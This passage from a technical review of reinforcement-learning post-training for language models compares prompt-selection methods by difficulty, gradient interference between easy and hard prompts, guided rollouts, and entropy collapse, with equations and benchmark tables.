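Filters that test each prompt before deciding whether to keep it waste the rollouts spent on the prompts they discard. Predicting a prompt's pass rate from earlier results avoids this, but a single measurement is a poor predictor. Kong and colleagues describe a problem that the model solved in all eight rollouts the last time it was sampled, but in only 69 per cent of 32 further attempts. A problem with that pass rate gets eight out of eight about 5 per cent of the time. Sampling prompts in proportion to 1−p, where p is the pass rate, also selects many prompts that the model never solves, and so produces many groups in which every answer is wrong.

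Their method, competence-difficulty alignment sampling (CDAS), averages over a prompt's whole history. It gives each prompt a difficulty D and the model a competence C, both starting at zero. At each visit it compares the expected pass rate with the measured one:

surprise = 1 / (1 + e^(D − C)) − measured pass rate

D is the average surprise over all visits to the prompt, and C is the negative of the average D over all prompts. Half of each batch comes from the prompts just above C in difficulty and half from those just below.

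If the estimates settle, a prompt whose difficulty D equals the model's competence C has a pass rate of 0.5 − C. The target pass rate therefore falls as competence rises, to about 0.3 for a model that solves 80 per cent of its training prompts on average. FADE, by contrast, shifts its focus towards easier prompts as the model improves. In practice, the average reward in CDAS batches settled at about 0.55, probably because D includes results from earlier visits, when the model was weaker.

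In the table near the start of this section, CDAS scored 45.9 after 110 steps, against 44.1 for random sampling, whose steps took about as long. CDAS had passed random sampling's final score after 55 steps. It beat dynamic sampling by only 0.4 points but took less than half the time. On programming problems with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, CDAS reached 18.2 per cent on LiveCodeBench v5, compared with 18.3 for dynamic sampling and 15.2 for random sampling.

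CDAS gets information about a prompt only when the model attempts it. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training*, instead train a small network on the results of all prompts, so that it can estimate the pass rate of a prompt the model has not yet attempted. Their method, GPS, gives priority to prompts with predicted pass rates near 0.5 and to prompts that differ from one another and from the previous batch. Random sampling needed 1.4 to 2.0 times as many steps as GPS, and GPS used up to 69 per cent fewer rollouts than dynamic sampling.

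Qu and colleagues also report training times. They trained two DeepSeek-R1 distilled models on 40,300 competition problems. MoPPS, an earlier predictor, treats each prompt separately.

| Selection rule | 1.5B: average score | 1.5B: hours | 7B: average score | 7B: hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 54.9 | 16 | 65.5 | 40 |
| MoPPS | 55.4 | 17 | 65.9 | 42 |
| Dynamic sampling | 56.5 | 30 | 67.0 | 77 |
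| GPS | 56.5 | 16 | 67.4 | 49 |

On the smaller model, GPS scored 1.6 points more than random sampling in the same 16 hours. This is the clearest evidence here that choosing prompts with success rates near one half can improve the result at equal compute. On the larger model, the gain was 1.9 points, but training took nine hours longer because the model wrote longer answers. Dynamic sampling took nearly twice as long as random sampling on both models, so random sampling might have closed some of the gap between them if it had run as long.

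Selecting prompts by difficulty may not account for all of the gains. When Qu and colleagues removed the preference for varied prompts, performance on countdown puzzles dropped substantially. A rule that selects prompts only by how close their pass rate is to 0.5 can fill a batch with similar problems.

### Faster learning and the final score

*Prompt Replay* (Baroian and Berger, 2026) finds prompts of middling difficulty with less computation. The method stores every prompt with a measured pass rate between 0.25 and 0.75 in a buffer. It reuses each prompt after at least ten steps, up to 15 times, starting with those whose pass rates are nearest 0.5. The model generates new rollouts each time. Up to three-quarters of a batch comes from the buffer and the rest from the full dataset.

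Baroian and Berger trained Llama-3.2-3B on one set of maths problems and Qwen3-8B on two. In all three experiments, the method produced fewer all-wrong groups and larger advantages, and accuracy on six benchmarks at first rose faster than the baseline. It then levelled off, and the baseline caught up. In two of the experiments they ran the baseline for longer, and it levelled off about two points higher than the method. This final deficit is uncertain, because they ran each configuration once and cite an estimate that similar runs vary by up to 2 per cent. It is clearer that the early lead disappeared, and a study that stopped sooner would have shown a gain.

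Prompt Replay saves time by avoiding rollouts that provide no training signal, but the speed-up also depended on the hardware. In one Qwen3-8B experiment, Baroian and Berger had to double the number of processors that generated rollouts. Some of these processors were then idle during weight updates, and the saving largely disappeared.

They blame the early plateau on reusing a small set of prompts too often. They also name two risks of any filter centred on a solve rate of one half. The model may forget prompts it had mastered, and prompts it almost never solves may never enter the range the filter selects. They reserved a quarter of each batch for fresh prompts to guard against both risks, but did not vary that share or measure whether the model forgot mastered prompts.

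## Measurements of interference between easy and hard prompts

Weights and filters determine how much each prompt contributes to an update, but the update also changes pass rates on other prompts. Researchers have looked for two harmful forms of this interference, in which training on hard prompts lowers average accuracy or training on easy prompts limits improvement on hard ones.

Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, measure the effect of prompts x and y on each other by the inner product of their pass-rate gradients:

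κ(x, y) = ∇p_x · ∇p_y

A small step of size η along ∇p_x changes the pass rate of y by about η · κ(x, y), so training on x raises y's pass rate if κ is positive and lowers it if κ is negative. Because κ is symmetric, training on y affects x in the same way.

### Why pass@k training can lower pass@1

Training for pass@k multiplies each prompt's pass@1 gradient by w = k(1−p)^(k−1), which is never negative, so the two gradients point in the same direction on any single prompt. Yet earlier experiments found that training for pass@k can lower pass@1. Barakat and colleagues show that the conflict appears only when the gradients of many prompts are averaged.

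Let J₁ be the average pass@1 over all prompts and J_k the average pass@k. The agreement score of a prompt is

a(x) = ∇p_x · ∇J₁

It gives the change in average pass@1 per unit of step along that prompt's gradient. The inner product of the two average gradients is then

∇J_k · ∇J₁ = average of w·a = (average w) · |∇J₁|² + cov(w, a)

A small pass@k update lowers pass@1 exactly when this sum is negative, which requires

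cov(w, a) < −(average w) · |∇J₁|²

Upweighting hard prompts lowers pass@1 when their gradients tend to oppose the average gradient and the extra weight is large enough that their harm exceeds the benefit from all other prompts.

Two equally common prompts are enough to produce the conflict:

| | Easy prompt | Hard prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Pass-rate gradient | (1, 0) | (−0.5, 0.3) | (0.25, 0.15) |
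| Agreement score | 0.25 | −0.08 | 0.085 |
| Pass@8 multiplier | 0.0000008 | 3.83 | 1.91 |

The inner product of the two prompts' gradients is −0.5, so the prompts interfere. Pass@8 training follows the hard prompt's gradient almost exactly. Per unit step along that gradient, the hard prompt's pass rate rises by 0.34 and the easy prompt's falls by 0.50, so average pass@1 falls by 0.08. The covariance of −0.316 outweighs the positive term of 0.163.

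The same identity holds for any multiplier c(p). In this example, average pass@1 falls whenever the hard prompt's multiplier is more than 3.1 times the easy prompt's. Under Dr. GRPO and GRPO, the two multipliers are equal, so average pass@1 rises. Under pass@2 and MaxRL, the hard prompt's multiplier is nine times the easy prompt's, so even these milder rules would lower average pass@1.

Barakat and colleagues also prove that if every strongly conflicting prompt has a lower pass rate than every other prompt, the gradients conflict for all k above some threshold. They acknowledge that real prompts may not meet this condition. If no pair of prompts has a negative κ, the gradients do not conflict for any k.

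### Gradient measurements on maths and code

To test this on real models, Barakat and colleagues sampled 2,000 problems from MATH and generated 32 answers to each. They used versions of Llama-8B and Qwen-7B that DeepSeek had trained on its R1 model's reasoning. To save computation, they measured gradients only for parameters in the final hidden layer. They kept only very easy and very hard prompts.

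For the Llama model, one such set had 464 easy prompts with pass rates above 0.85 and 86 hard prompts with pass rates below 0.10. The easy prompts mostly had positive agreement scores, and the hard ones mostly had negative scores. The average score was 0.0028 with equal weights but −0.0011 with pass@k weights, so the two gradients conflicted. For the Qwen model, with 627 easy and 29 hard prompts, the average fell from 0.030 with equal weights to −0.27 with pass@k weights. The conflict also appeared with every other pair of cut-offs tested on the Llama model.

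These tests made a conflict easy to find. The reported weights match k = 32, at which easy prompts have almost no influence. The weights also imply that the model solved each hard prompt in the Llama set only one to three times in 32 attempts, so each of those gradients is estimated from very few correct answers. Prompts of medium difficulty would add little to the pass@32 gradient, but leaving them out changes the average pass@1 gradient that the others are compared with.

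Barakat and colleagues found that most pairs of programming prompts helped each other. The share of pairs with a negative κ was 5.6 per cent for Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on HumanEval, a set of 164 short problems, and 23.3 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B on 60 problems from MBPP, a similar set.

Most of the strongest conflicts were between two easy prompts. The five most negative pairs on HumanEval involved only prompts with pass rates of 0.69 or more, as did four of the five most negative pairs on MBPP. But the model solved both prompts in the most negative HumanEval pair on every attempt. A prompt with a pass rate of exactly 1 has a gradient of zero, so that pair's negative value is probably estimation error, and the values for other pairs may be too.

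### A training run that optimised pass@8

Barakat and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct for pass@8. They ran the experiment five times, each with a different random sample of 2,000 MATH problems, and updated only a small set of added parameters (LoRA). Every 125 steps, they tested the model on 500 other problems and measured the cosine of the angle between the pass@1 and pass@8 gradients. A negative cosine means the gradients conflict.

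| Step | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@8 (%) | Cosine between gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.1 | 83.8 | 0.03 |
| 125 | 69.8 | 84.5 | −0.07 |
| 250 | 69.2 | 85.0 | −0.15 |
| 375 | 68.5 | 85.0 | −0.13 |
| 500 | 67.7 | 85.5 | −0.25 |

Pass@1 fell by 2.4 points and pass@8 rose by 1.65, each with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about ±0.5 points. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain the negative cosines, because both gradients came from the same rollouts and shared noise tends to make two estimates look more alike. However, the experiment had no comparison run trained for pass@1, so the training set-up may have caused some of the decline in pass@1. It also covered only one small model, which already solved 70 per cent of the test problems in one attempt.

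### Ray interference

Ordinary training can cause the opposite harm. In the two-prompt example, a step along the average pass@1 gradient raises the easy prompt's pass rate by 0.25 and lowers the hard prompt's by 0.08. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, described this effect in reinforcement learning generally and named it after a plot that resembled a ray fish. It requires two conditions:

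- The tasks interfere, so progress on one can undo progress on another.
- The model learns from its own attempts, so it learns slowly on tasks where it performs badly.

Their smallest example has two situations, each with a different correct action. The model has a separate parameter for each situation and one shared parameter that favours one action over the other. The cosine between the two gradients is always −0.5. If p₁ and p₂ are the success rates, they change under ordinary policy-gradient training at the rates

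dp₁/dt = 2u₁² − u₁u₂ and dp₂/dt = 2u₂² − u₁u₂

where u = p(1−p). The success rate p₁ therefore falls whenever u₂ is more than twice u₁. If p₁ is 0.01, it falls for as long as p₂ is between about 0.02 and 0.98. The model starts to improve on the hard task only after almost mastering the easy one, and by then p₁ is even lower. Overall performance stays flat until the hard task recovers. With eight tasks, the model tended to learn the later ones one at a time, and each plateau lasted exponentially longer than the one before.

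The plateaus disappear if the model learns from the correct action directly, as in supervised learning. This is equivalent to maximising log p, the objective behind MaxRL. The rate for p₁ becomes

dp₁/dt = u₁ · [2(1−p₁) − (1−p₂)]

At p₁ = 0.01 this is positive for every value of p₂. Performance now drops on the easy task instead, with p₂ falling whenever it is above about 0.5 while p₁ is still 0.01. The drop is temporary, since the model can eventually master both tasks. In this example, weighting hard prompts changes which task gets worse but does not remove the interference.

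### Adding easier problems to a hard training set

In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) looked for ray interference in a language model. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 256 maths problems that it had failed in all 128 attempts at each. In other runs, they added 256 easier problems, which the model initially solved either about 30 or about 60 per cent of the time. With the easier problems added, the share of hard problems solved at least once rose faster at first but levelled off lower than when the model trained on hard problems alone. The problems with 60 per cent success did more harm than those with 30 per cent.

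Qu and colleagues also trained on one hard problem together with one easy problem. Compared with training on the hard problem alone, adding an easy problem with unrelated text greatly slowed learning of the hard one. Adding a closely related easy problem did much less harm, though they write in one place that it slightly sped up learning and in another that it slowed it. The difference between the two easy problems might be due to chance, because learning of the hard problem starts only after a first lucky success. Their difficulty does not explain it, since they had similar initial success rates.

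The next table gives results for larger mixtures. The easier problems are again ones the model sometimes solved before training. HMMT is a mathematics competition that is usually harder than AIME. In the runs with guidance, half of the training prompts for each hard problem included part of a solution, but no test prompts did.

| Training problems | Hard set, pass@1 | Hard set, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
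|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 7.4 | 48.1 | 29.1 |
| 256 hard | 13.6 | 32.9 | 49.6 | 31.0 |
| 256 hard, 256 easier | 8.2 | 23.8 | 57.2 | 37.2 |
| 256 hard, 1,000 easier | 2.2 | 25.1 | 61.9 | 37.0 |
| 256 hard with guidance | 15.5 | 42.5 | 53.1 | 37.8 |
| 256 hard with guidance, 256 easier | 14.3 | 38.9 | 58.8 | 38.1 |
| 256 hard with guidance, 1,000 easier | 14.0 | 36.4 | 62.0 | 40.5 |

Without guidance, adding 1,000 easier problems cut pass@1 on the hard set from 13.6 to 2.2 per cent. Some of this loss may come from dilution rather than interference. If all runs had the same number of steps, the model would have attempted each hard problem only a fifth as often. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes this problem in large mixed datasets, where the model rarely gets repeated chances at any particular hard problem. Dilution would also explain why pass@16 on the hard set was about the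 same with 1,000 easier problems as with 256, while pass@1 was much lower. The model still found solutions to about as many hard problems, but had fewer chances to reinforce them. Dilution explains the plateau less well, because it should slow learning rather than stop it.

Adding 1,000 easier problems also helped on new problems. Compared with training on the hard set alone, it raised pass@1 by 12 points on AIME and 6 points on HMMT, even though the model learned less about the hard training problems.

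### Guided rollouts

As a remedy, Qu and colleagues propose guiding the model with the opening section of a written solution. For each hard problem, they look for the shortest section that lets the original model reach the correct answer at least once. If no section works, they use a random one shorter than a quarter of the solution. The model receives the problem and this section, with an instruction to continue from there. Half of the training prompts for hard problems include such a section. The model learns only from its own continuations and does not learn to imitate the written solution.

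Guidance removes one of the two conditions for ray interference. A hint raises a hard problem's pass rate, so the problem produces a gradient from the start, before the model has mastered the easier problems. With guidance, adding 1,000 easier problems lowered pass@1 on the hard set only from 15.5 to 14.0 per cent.

The improvement also has to carry over to prompts without hints. Qu and colleagues suggest that it does because reasoning models often go back over earlier steps, so a model continuing from a hint revisits ideas that it could also reach by itself. To test this, they told the model not to repeat or refer to any part of the hint. It then solved more problems with hints and fewer without them, as expected if their explanation is right.

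Changing the prompt weights could not have replaced the hints. Qu and colleagues also trained the model for pass@k on the hard problems, but this could not help with prompts that had no correct rollouts. Larger values of k lowered both average accuracy and the number of problems solved. Qu and colleagues attribute the decline to their pass@k estimator, which gives some reward to wrong rollouts when the group contains a correct one. This narrows the reward gap between right and wrong answers and slows learning from rare successes.

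### Losses during ordinary training

In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) measured interference during standard training on about 40,000 maths problems. They saved answers the model gave before training and tracked how the probability of the correct ones changed after updates on other problems. The probability fell by growing amounts as training went on. Pass@1 rose on four benchmarks, but pass@256 dropped below its starting level after about 300 steps. Between pairs of checkpoints, larger losses of probability tended to accompany larger drops in pass@128.

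A saved answer can become less probable without the pass rate falling, since the model may have switched to another correct solution. In one case, however, switching hurt Qwen2.5-Math, which sometimes solves problems by writing code and sometimes by reasoning in words. Reasoning in words worked better on the training problems, and the model gradually stopped writing code. It lost coverage on Minerva, the test of university-level questions, where code had initially worked better.

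Nguyen and colleagues then trained only on problems the model failed when it chose the most probable token at every step, and added a penalty for making the original model's answers less likely. The table gives pass@1 and pass@256 on Minerva.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | Failed problems and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16.8 / 70.7 | 24.0 / 65.1 | 23.1 / 68.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 11.6 / 66.9 | 29.4 / 60.7 | 30.4 / 71.7 |
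| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 8.3 / 49.3 | 15.8 / 50.7 | 17.0 / 57.4 |

The method improved coverage over GRPO for all three models with little change in pass@1. On MATH-500, its pass@1 was 0.5 to 1.9 points below GRPO's. Favouring harder problems thus reduced accuracy far less than one might expect from the experiments on pass@k training. The penalty may have prevented some of the loss, but the comparison does not separate its effect from that of the problem selection.

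### When transfer outweighs interference

The FADE experiments on software tasks point the other way. As described earlier, the model improved as much on tasks it had never trained on as on its training tasks. A simple calculation shows how other prompts can matter more than a prompt's own gradient. In a batch of N prompts, the pass rate of prompt x changes by about

(η/N) · [c(p_x) · |∇p_x|² + sum over all other prompts y of c(p_y) · κ(x, y)]

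Gradients that are almost perpendicular in pairs can have a large combined effect. Suppose the batch has 512 prompts with equal multipliers and gradients of equal length. If the cosine between x's gradient and the others averages only 0.02, the other prompts together contribute ten times as much as x itself. If it averages −0.002, they cancel x's own contribution.

With equal multipliers, interference cannot lower average pass@1 in a small enough step, because the average change is proportional to |∇J₁|². But it can lower the pass rates of some prompts and so reduce coverage. Decugis and colleagues simulated training in which updates on one prompt did not affect the others. No prompt's pass rate could fall, so coverage could not drop below its initial level. To reproduce a drop below that level, they had to add a term that raised high success probabilities and lowered low ones. The coverage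 losses under GRPO in earlier experiments are therefore indirect evidence of interference.

Prompt similarity probably affects which influence dominates. Software tasks share many steps, such as finding the right file, editing it and running tests, so practice on one task should help with others. The hard problems in the POPE experiments may have required ideas that the easier ones did not teach. *RL Grokking Recipe* likewise reports that adding loosely related kinds of problems does not reliably make hard ones easier to learn.

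Interference may also become more important later in training, once the gains shared across prompts run out. Early on, a model can learn to use the expected format and finish within the length limit, which helps with almost every prompt. In the software experiments by Decugis and colleagues, the shared gain per step fell about tenfold within the first 150 to 200 steps, although the learning rate stayed constant. The harm that Nguyen and colleagues measured grew during training, and the gradients in the pass@8 experiment increasingly opposed each other. However, these observations come from different models and tasks.

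The balance also depends on how unequal the weights are. For pass rates of 0.1 and 0.9, the hard prompt's weight is nine times the easy prompt's under MaxRL with large groups, but almost five million times under pass@8. A few hard prompts that conflict with the easier ones can therefore determine the direction of a pass@8 update, while under MaxRL they have to outweigh many easier prompts with non-negligible weights.

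Barakat and colleagues suggest capping the multiplier or reducing the weight of prompts with negative agreement scores, but they have not tested either. Agreement scores are also hardest to measure for the prompts with the largest weights, because these are the hardest prompts and produce few correct rollouts.

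## Measurements of entropy, exploration and stability

Training can fail through entropy collapse or entropy explosion. In entropy collapse, entropy falls so far that groups stop containing a mix of right and wrong rollouts, and learning stalls. In entropy explosion, entropy rises so far that the model picks tokens almost at random and its answers become incoherent. Prompt difficulty and the balance between reinforcing correct rollouts and penalising wrong ones both affect which failure is more likely.

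### Regularisation on easy and hard sets

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) used about 120,000 Nvidia H200 GPU-hours in *IsoCompute Playbook* to study how to divide a budget of rollouts. Most of their runs trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one of two sets of maths problems. The "easy" set had 6,000 problems with measured pass rates between 0.3 and 0.6, which is near the middle of the scale. The hard set had 5,000 problems that the model solved at most once in 16 attempts (a pass rate of 0.0625 or less).

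One study tested two common regularisers together: a KL penalty and an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading its probability over more tokens. On the easy set, entropy collapsed without enough regularisation, and using both terms gave the highest reward. On the hard set, the same terms made training unstable, and an entropy bonus could make entropy and answer length explode. Removing both terms made training steadier and raised the reward. Training on mixed sets was also most stable without them.

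One reason is that the bonus acts even on groups that provide no reward signal. With 16 rollouts, a prompt with p = 0.01 produces only wrong answers 85 per cent of the time, and in those groups no reward gradient opposes the bonus. According to *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026), the bonus also amplifies many near-zero token probabilities, and the effect grows with answer length. When Cheng and colleagues switched off the regularisers for zero-variance groups, the explosion became milder but still occurred when the model found a rare success.

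In the POPE experiments, Qu and colleagues saw the same instability on problems that the model had failed in all 128 attempts. Ordinary training eventually produced some reward on about 6 per cent of them. Adding an entropy bonus and a KL penalty solved no more problems, and entropy rose sharply early on and stayed high. Raising the upper clipping limit, to give rare correct answers more influence, also increased entropy without solving more problems. Qu and colleagues explain that a single gradient step towards an unusual answer weakens the model's usual choices but does not make the new answer likely, so the model becomes less certain without learning the solution. The two teams overlap, so these results are not fully independent.

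### More rollouts per prompt

Cheng and colleagues found that the best number of rollouts per prompt grows with the total rollout budget (prompts per step × rollouts per prompt × steps) and then levels off. With 32 prompts per step, the best number reached 512 on the easy set. It levelled off sooner on the hard set, where 512 rollouts per prompt gave a lower final score than smaller groups, probably because many went to problems the model never solved.

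Extra rollouts helped in different ways on the easy and hard sets. Cheng and colleagues measured best@4, the share of problems solved at least once in four attempts, and worst@4, the share solved in all four. On the easy set, the best group size was larger for worst@4 than for best@4, so the extra rollouts mainly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. On the hard set, the best group size was larger for best@4, and large groups mainly helped the model find rare successes. On problems with no success in 128 attempts, larger groups kept raising best@4, but worst@4 was highest with 64 rollouts.

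For a single problem, theory favours more steps over larger groups. Cheng and colleagues give a bound on the remaining error after t steps with n rollouts each:

error ≤ A/(n·t) + B/t

With n·t fixed, only the second term can change, and more steps make it smaller. They attribute the opposite result in practice to interference. On the easy set, every problem started with a pass rate between 0.3 and 0.6. At equal compute, training with 8 rollouts per prompt raised many of these rates towards 1, but some fell to near 0. With 128 rollouts, the pass rates improved more evenly. On the hard set, 128 rollouts left fewer problems unsolved.

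Two other differences between the runs could contribute to the uneven pass rates. First, at equal compute, the run with 8 rollouts makes 16 times as many updates as the run with 128. The learning rate grew with the square root of the batch size, so it was a quarter as large for each of these updates, but its sum over the run was still four times as large. Second, larger groups change GRPO's weights. By Davis and Recht's formula, the multiplier at p = 0.01 rises from 2.6 with 8 rollouts to 8.3 with 128, while at p = 0.5 it only rises from 1.9 to 2.0.

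A further experiment makes it less likely that larger groups help by changing the prompt weights. Cheng and colleagues generated 256 rollouts per prompt and used all of them to calculate the advantages, but updated the model on a random 64. The updates therefore used the prompt weights and accurate baseline of a large group, yet the model did about as well as with ordinary training on 64 rollouts and worse than with training on all 256. The researchers conclude that the benefit comes from broader exploration, but a less noisy gradient could also explain the result. They also did not test groups as small as eight, where the weights differ most.

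### Reinforcing successes and penalising failures

Under Dr. GRPO, the advantages in a group sum to zero. If two of eight rollouts are correct, each correct one gets 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25, for totals of 1.5 and −1.5. Decugis and colleagues divided all negative advantages by a constant δ. Setting δ to 0.5 doubles the penalties, so the group total in this example becomes −1.5. Values above 1 shrink the penalties, and as δ approaches infinity the model learns only from its correct answers.

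On Qwen2.5-7B, reinforcing successes more strongly (δ above 1) made entropy collapse, and punishing failures more strongly (δ below 1) inflated it. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern with a more extreme change to GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Training only on positive advantages ended with an entropy of 0.015, and training only on negative ones ended with 0.88.

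Decugis and colleagues trace the effect to the optimiser. Changing δ is equivalent to rescaling the balanced advantages and adding the same constant to every rollout in the group. In plain gradient steps the constant cancels on average. Most training runs, however, use Adam or its variant AdamW, which adjusts the step size of each parameter separately. The effect on a token that never appears in the rollouts works as follows:

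1. When the model samples a token with advantage A, the gradient also changes the score of every other token j by −A · π_j, where π_j is the probability of token j.
2. A token that no rollout contains receives only these side effects. Over a batch they add up to −(sum of advantages) · π_j.
3. If the advantages sum to zero, the side effects cancel. If penalties dominate, the sum is negative and the score of the unsampled token rises.
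4. In plain gradient descent this rise is negligible, because π_j is tiny.
5. Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its usual size. A tiny but consistent gradient therefore produces a step of nearly full size.

Qwen2.5-7B has a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens, most of which are irrelevant to a given solution. Raising the probabilities of all these irrelevant tokens increases entropy. If reinforcement dominates, the same process lowers their probabilities and concentrates probability on the tokens the model already uses.

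Jin and colleagues explain collapse more simply. The model samples likely tokens most often, so positive advantages mostly reinforce tokens that are already likely. But frequent sampling alone is not enough to cause collapse. If every sampled token had an advantage of 1, the score of a token with probability 0.9 would rise by 0.1 nine times in ten and fall by 0.9 once in ten, with no net change. If an optimiser makes all these steps about equally large, however, the nine rises outweigh the one fall. The effect of a negative advantage also depends on the token's probability. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) finds that penalising a likely token raises entropy, while penalising an unlikely one lowers it.

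The trained weights are consistent with the explanation based on unsampled tokens. In runs with unbalanced advantages, more than 99.9 per cent of tokens, including those for Thai and Arabic text, moved in the same direction along the main component of the change in the output layer. With strong penalties (δ = 0.3), about 97 per cent of the total weight change in the 7B model was in this layer, compared with less than 10 per cent under Dr. GRPO. The effect was much weaker in the 32B model.

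The proof covers only a simplified Adam with no memory of earlier gradients and no small constant in its denominator. The real runs used a constant of 10⁻⁸, so tokens with gradients far below that would barely move. Decugis and colleagues also note that their result explains the direction of the entropy change but not its size.

### Difficulty rules that change the balance

Many rules that target difficulty also change the balance between positive and negative updates. The table gives the sum of the advantages in a group of eight responses for several rules from earlier sections. The values for HA-DW, which compares each prompt with the model's recent accuracy, are for a recent accuracy of 0.5 and λ = 1.

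| Rule | 1 of 8 correct | 4 of 8 correct | 7 of 8 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO, GRPO, MaxRL, α = 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dr. GRPO with doubled penalties | −0.9 | −2.0 | −0.9 |
| Pass@8, using only lone successes | +1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-sided rule (1−p for correct, p for wrong) | +0.7 | 0 | −0.7 |
| HA-DW | +2.0 | 0 | −2.0 |

Some results that look like effects of difficulty may therefore come from the balance. Learning only from successes, as the pass@8 rule does, by itself favours entropy collapse, which could explain some of that rule's poor scores on LiveCodeBench. The two-sided rule's high AIME scores on the 32B model may also come from the balance rather than from difficulty. The rules of Heckel and colleagues also make the total negative, because they penalise failed groups.

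Comparisons between the rules in the first row, including α = 2 against Dr. GRPO and MaxRL against GRPO, largely avoid this problem. Some of it remains because every token in a rollout carries the rollout's advantage. If wrong answers are longer than correct ones, penalties dominate even when the rollouts' advantages sum to zero.

Changing δ also changes the prompt weights, so the reverse confusion is possible too. Under the general rule of Thrampoulidis and colleagues, the multiplier becomes (1−p) + p/δ, which is 1 + p when penalties double. The shares of effective weight for prompts with pass rates of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 then change from 21, 58 and 21 per cent to 15, 58 and 27 per cent. Decugis and colleagues designed their experiment to isolate the balance, but it also moves some weight from hard prompts to easy ones.

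### Entropy, diversity and learning speed

Across the rules that Decugis and colleagues compared, higher entropy went with lower diversity, measured by pass@100. The table shows this pattern for doubled penalties, which raised entropy in the 7B model. This suggests that entropy is a poor sign of exploration, since a model that explores more should solve a wider range of problems.

| Benchmark | Dr. GRPO, pass@1 | Doubled penalties, pass@1 | Dr. GRPO, pass@100 | Doubled penalties, pass@100 |
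|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 37.4 | 35.7 | 62.5 | 60.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 52.6 | 53.4 | 80.6 | 79.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 37.9 | 43.1 | 81.4 | 79.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 24.6 | 26.6 | 68.3 | 66.0 |

Pass@100 was only one to two points lower on all four benchmarks, and the extra weight on easy prompts may have contributed. The negative relation between entropy and pass@100 also does not hold within every method. When Decugis and colleagues raised the entropy target of their FADE scheduler from 0.5 to 1.3, pass@100 rose from 79.6 to 80.8 on AIME 2024 and from 67.5 to 70.7 on AIME 2025. Their results are good evidence that entropy does not reliably predict coverage, but weaker evidence that high entropy reduces it.

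Jin and colleagues seem to find the opposite, a correlation of 0.88 between entropy and answer diversity during training. However, they measured diversity by the share of distinct word sequences, which a model can raise by rewording the same failed approach without solving another problem. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) reports that even varied wording can disappear while entropy is high. In a DAPO run, the high-entropy tokens at first included many words such as "wait" and "perhaps", but later were mostly stock connectives such as "so" and "let".

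Jin and colleagues' benchmark results suggest that entropy matters mainly when it is very low. The table shows five of their runs, with scores averaged over five maths benchmarks.

| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Final entropy | Average accuracy | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive advantages only | 0.015 | 42.3 | 67.7 |
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
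| GRPO, higher upper clipping limit | 0.539 | 44.0 | 73.8 |
| Negative advantages only | 0.884 | 42.7 | 73.5 |

In their full comparison of training methods, the four runs that ended with entropy below 0.02 had pass@64 scores between 67.7 and 71.3. The ten runs that ended above 0.1 scored between 72.0 and 75.8, but higher entropy within this group brought no further gain. Outside mathematics, the run with only negative advantages had the lowest average pass@64, at 44.3, down from 55.3 before training. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) likewise found that keeping entropy at a moderate level was not enough for good performance when training on few examples.

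Decugis and colleagues found that runs with lower entropy did not learn faster. A model can also become more accurate without losing entropy. When Jin and colleagues used an adaptive bonus to hold entropy near its initial level, accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and passed that of ordinary GRPO, which had improved quickly at first and then levelled off as entropy collapsed.

### Collapse on easy prompts and noise on hard ones

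Easy prompts carry the greater risk of collapse. They supply many correct rollouts, and repeated reinforcement makes those answers more likely until the rollouts in each group no longer vary. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) describes how this collapse can sustain itself, because the model then has no gradient to recover with. The main effect in that study was that the model sampled correct solutions less often, while the set of problems it could solve shrank much less. Training that favours hard prompts can also collapse, as FADE did without its entropy control while favouring moderately hard ones.

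The main risk with hard prompts is noisy updates, because they rely on a few lucky answers that may contain many irrelevant steps. When Cheng and colleagues varied the number of prompts per step on their hard set, the score rose and fell with no clear trend, which they interpreted as a sign of unstable optimisation. If noisy updates also raise entropy, their harm can accumulate. *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026) tested this on a question-answering task by filtering updates according to their effect on entropy. Letting through more entropy-raising updates caused reward to collapse after about 700 steps. Removing more of the entropy-lowering updates brought the collapse forward to about 150 steps. Both effects had the same direction across three random seeds.

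Cheng and colleagues also tested whether easier prompts can stabilise training on hard ones. Training only on problems with no success in 128 attempts caused severe forgetting of easier problems. Replacing half of the set with problems at pass rates of 0.3 to 0.6 prevented most of the forgetting, with little loss of performance on the hard problems. Adding problems at 0.6 to 0.9 did not help and sometimes hurt, but they replaced half of the problems at 0.3 to 0.6, and having fewer of those may explain the result.

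Easier prompts reduced progress on hard problems more in Qu and colleagues' POPE experiments than in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. However, Qu and colleagues measured progress on the hard problems the model trained on, while Cheng and colleagues tested on other hard problems. Easier prompts may slow the learning of particular hard problems more than they slow progress on hard problems in general.

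## Reports from large training runs

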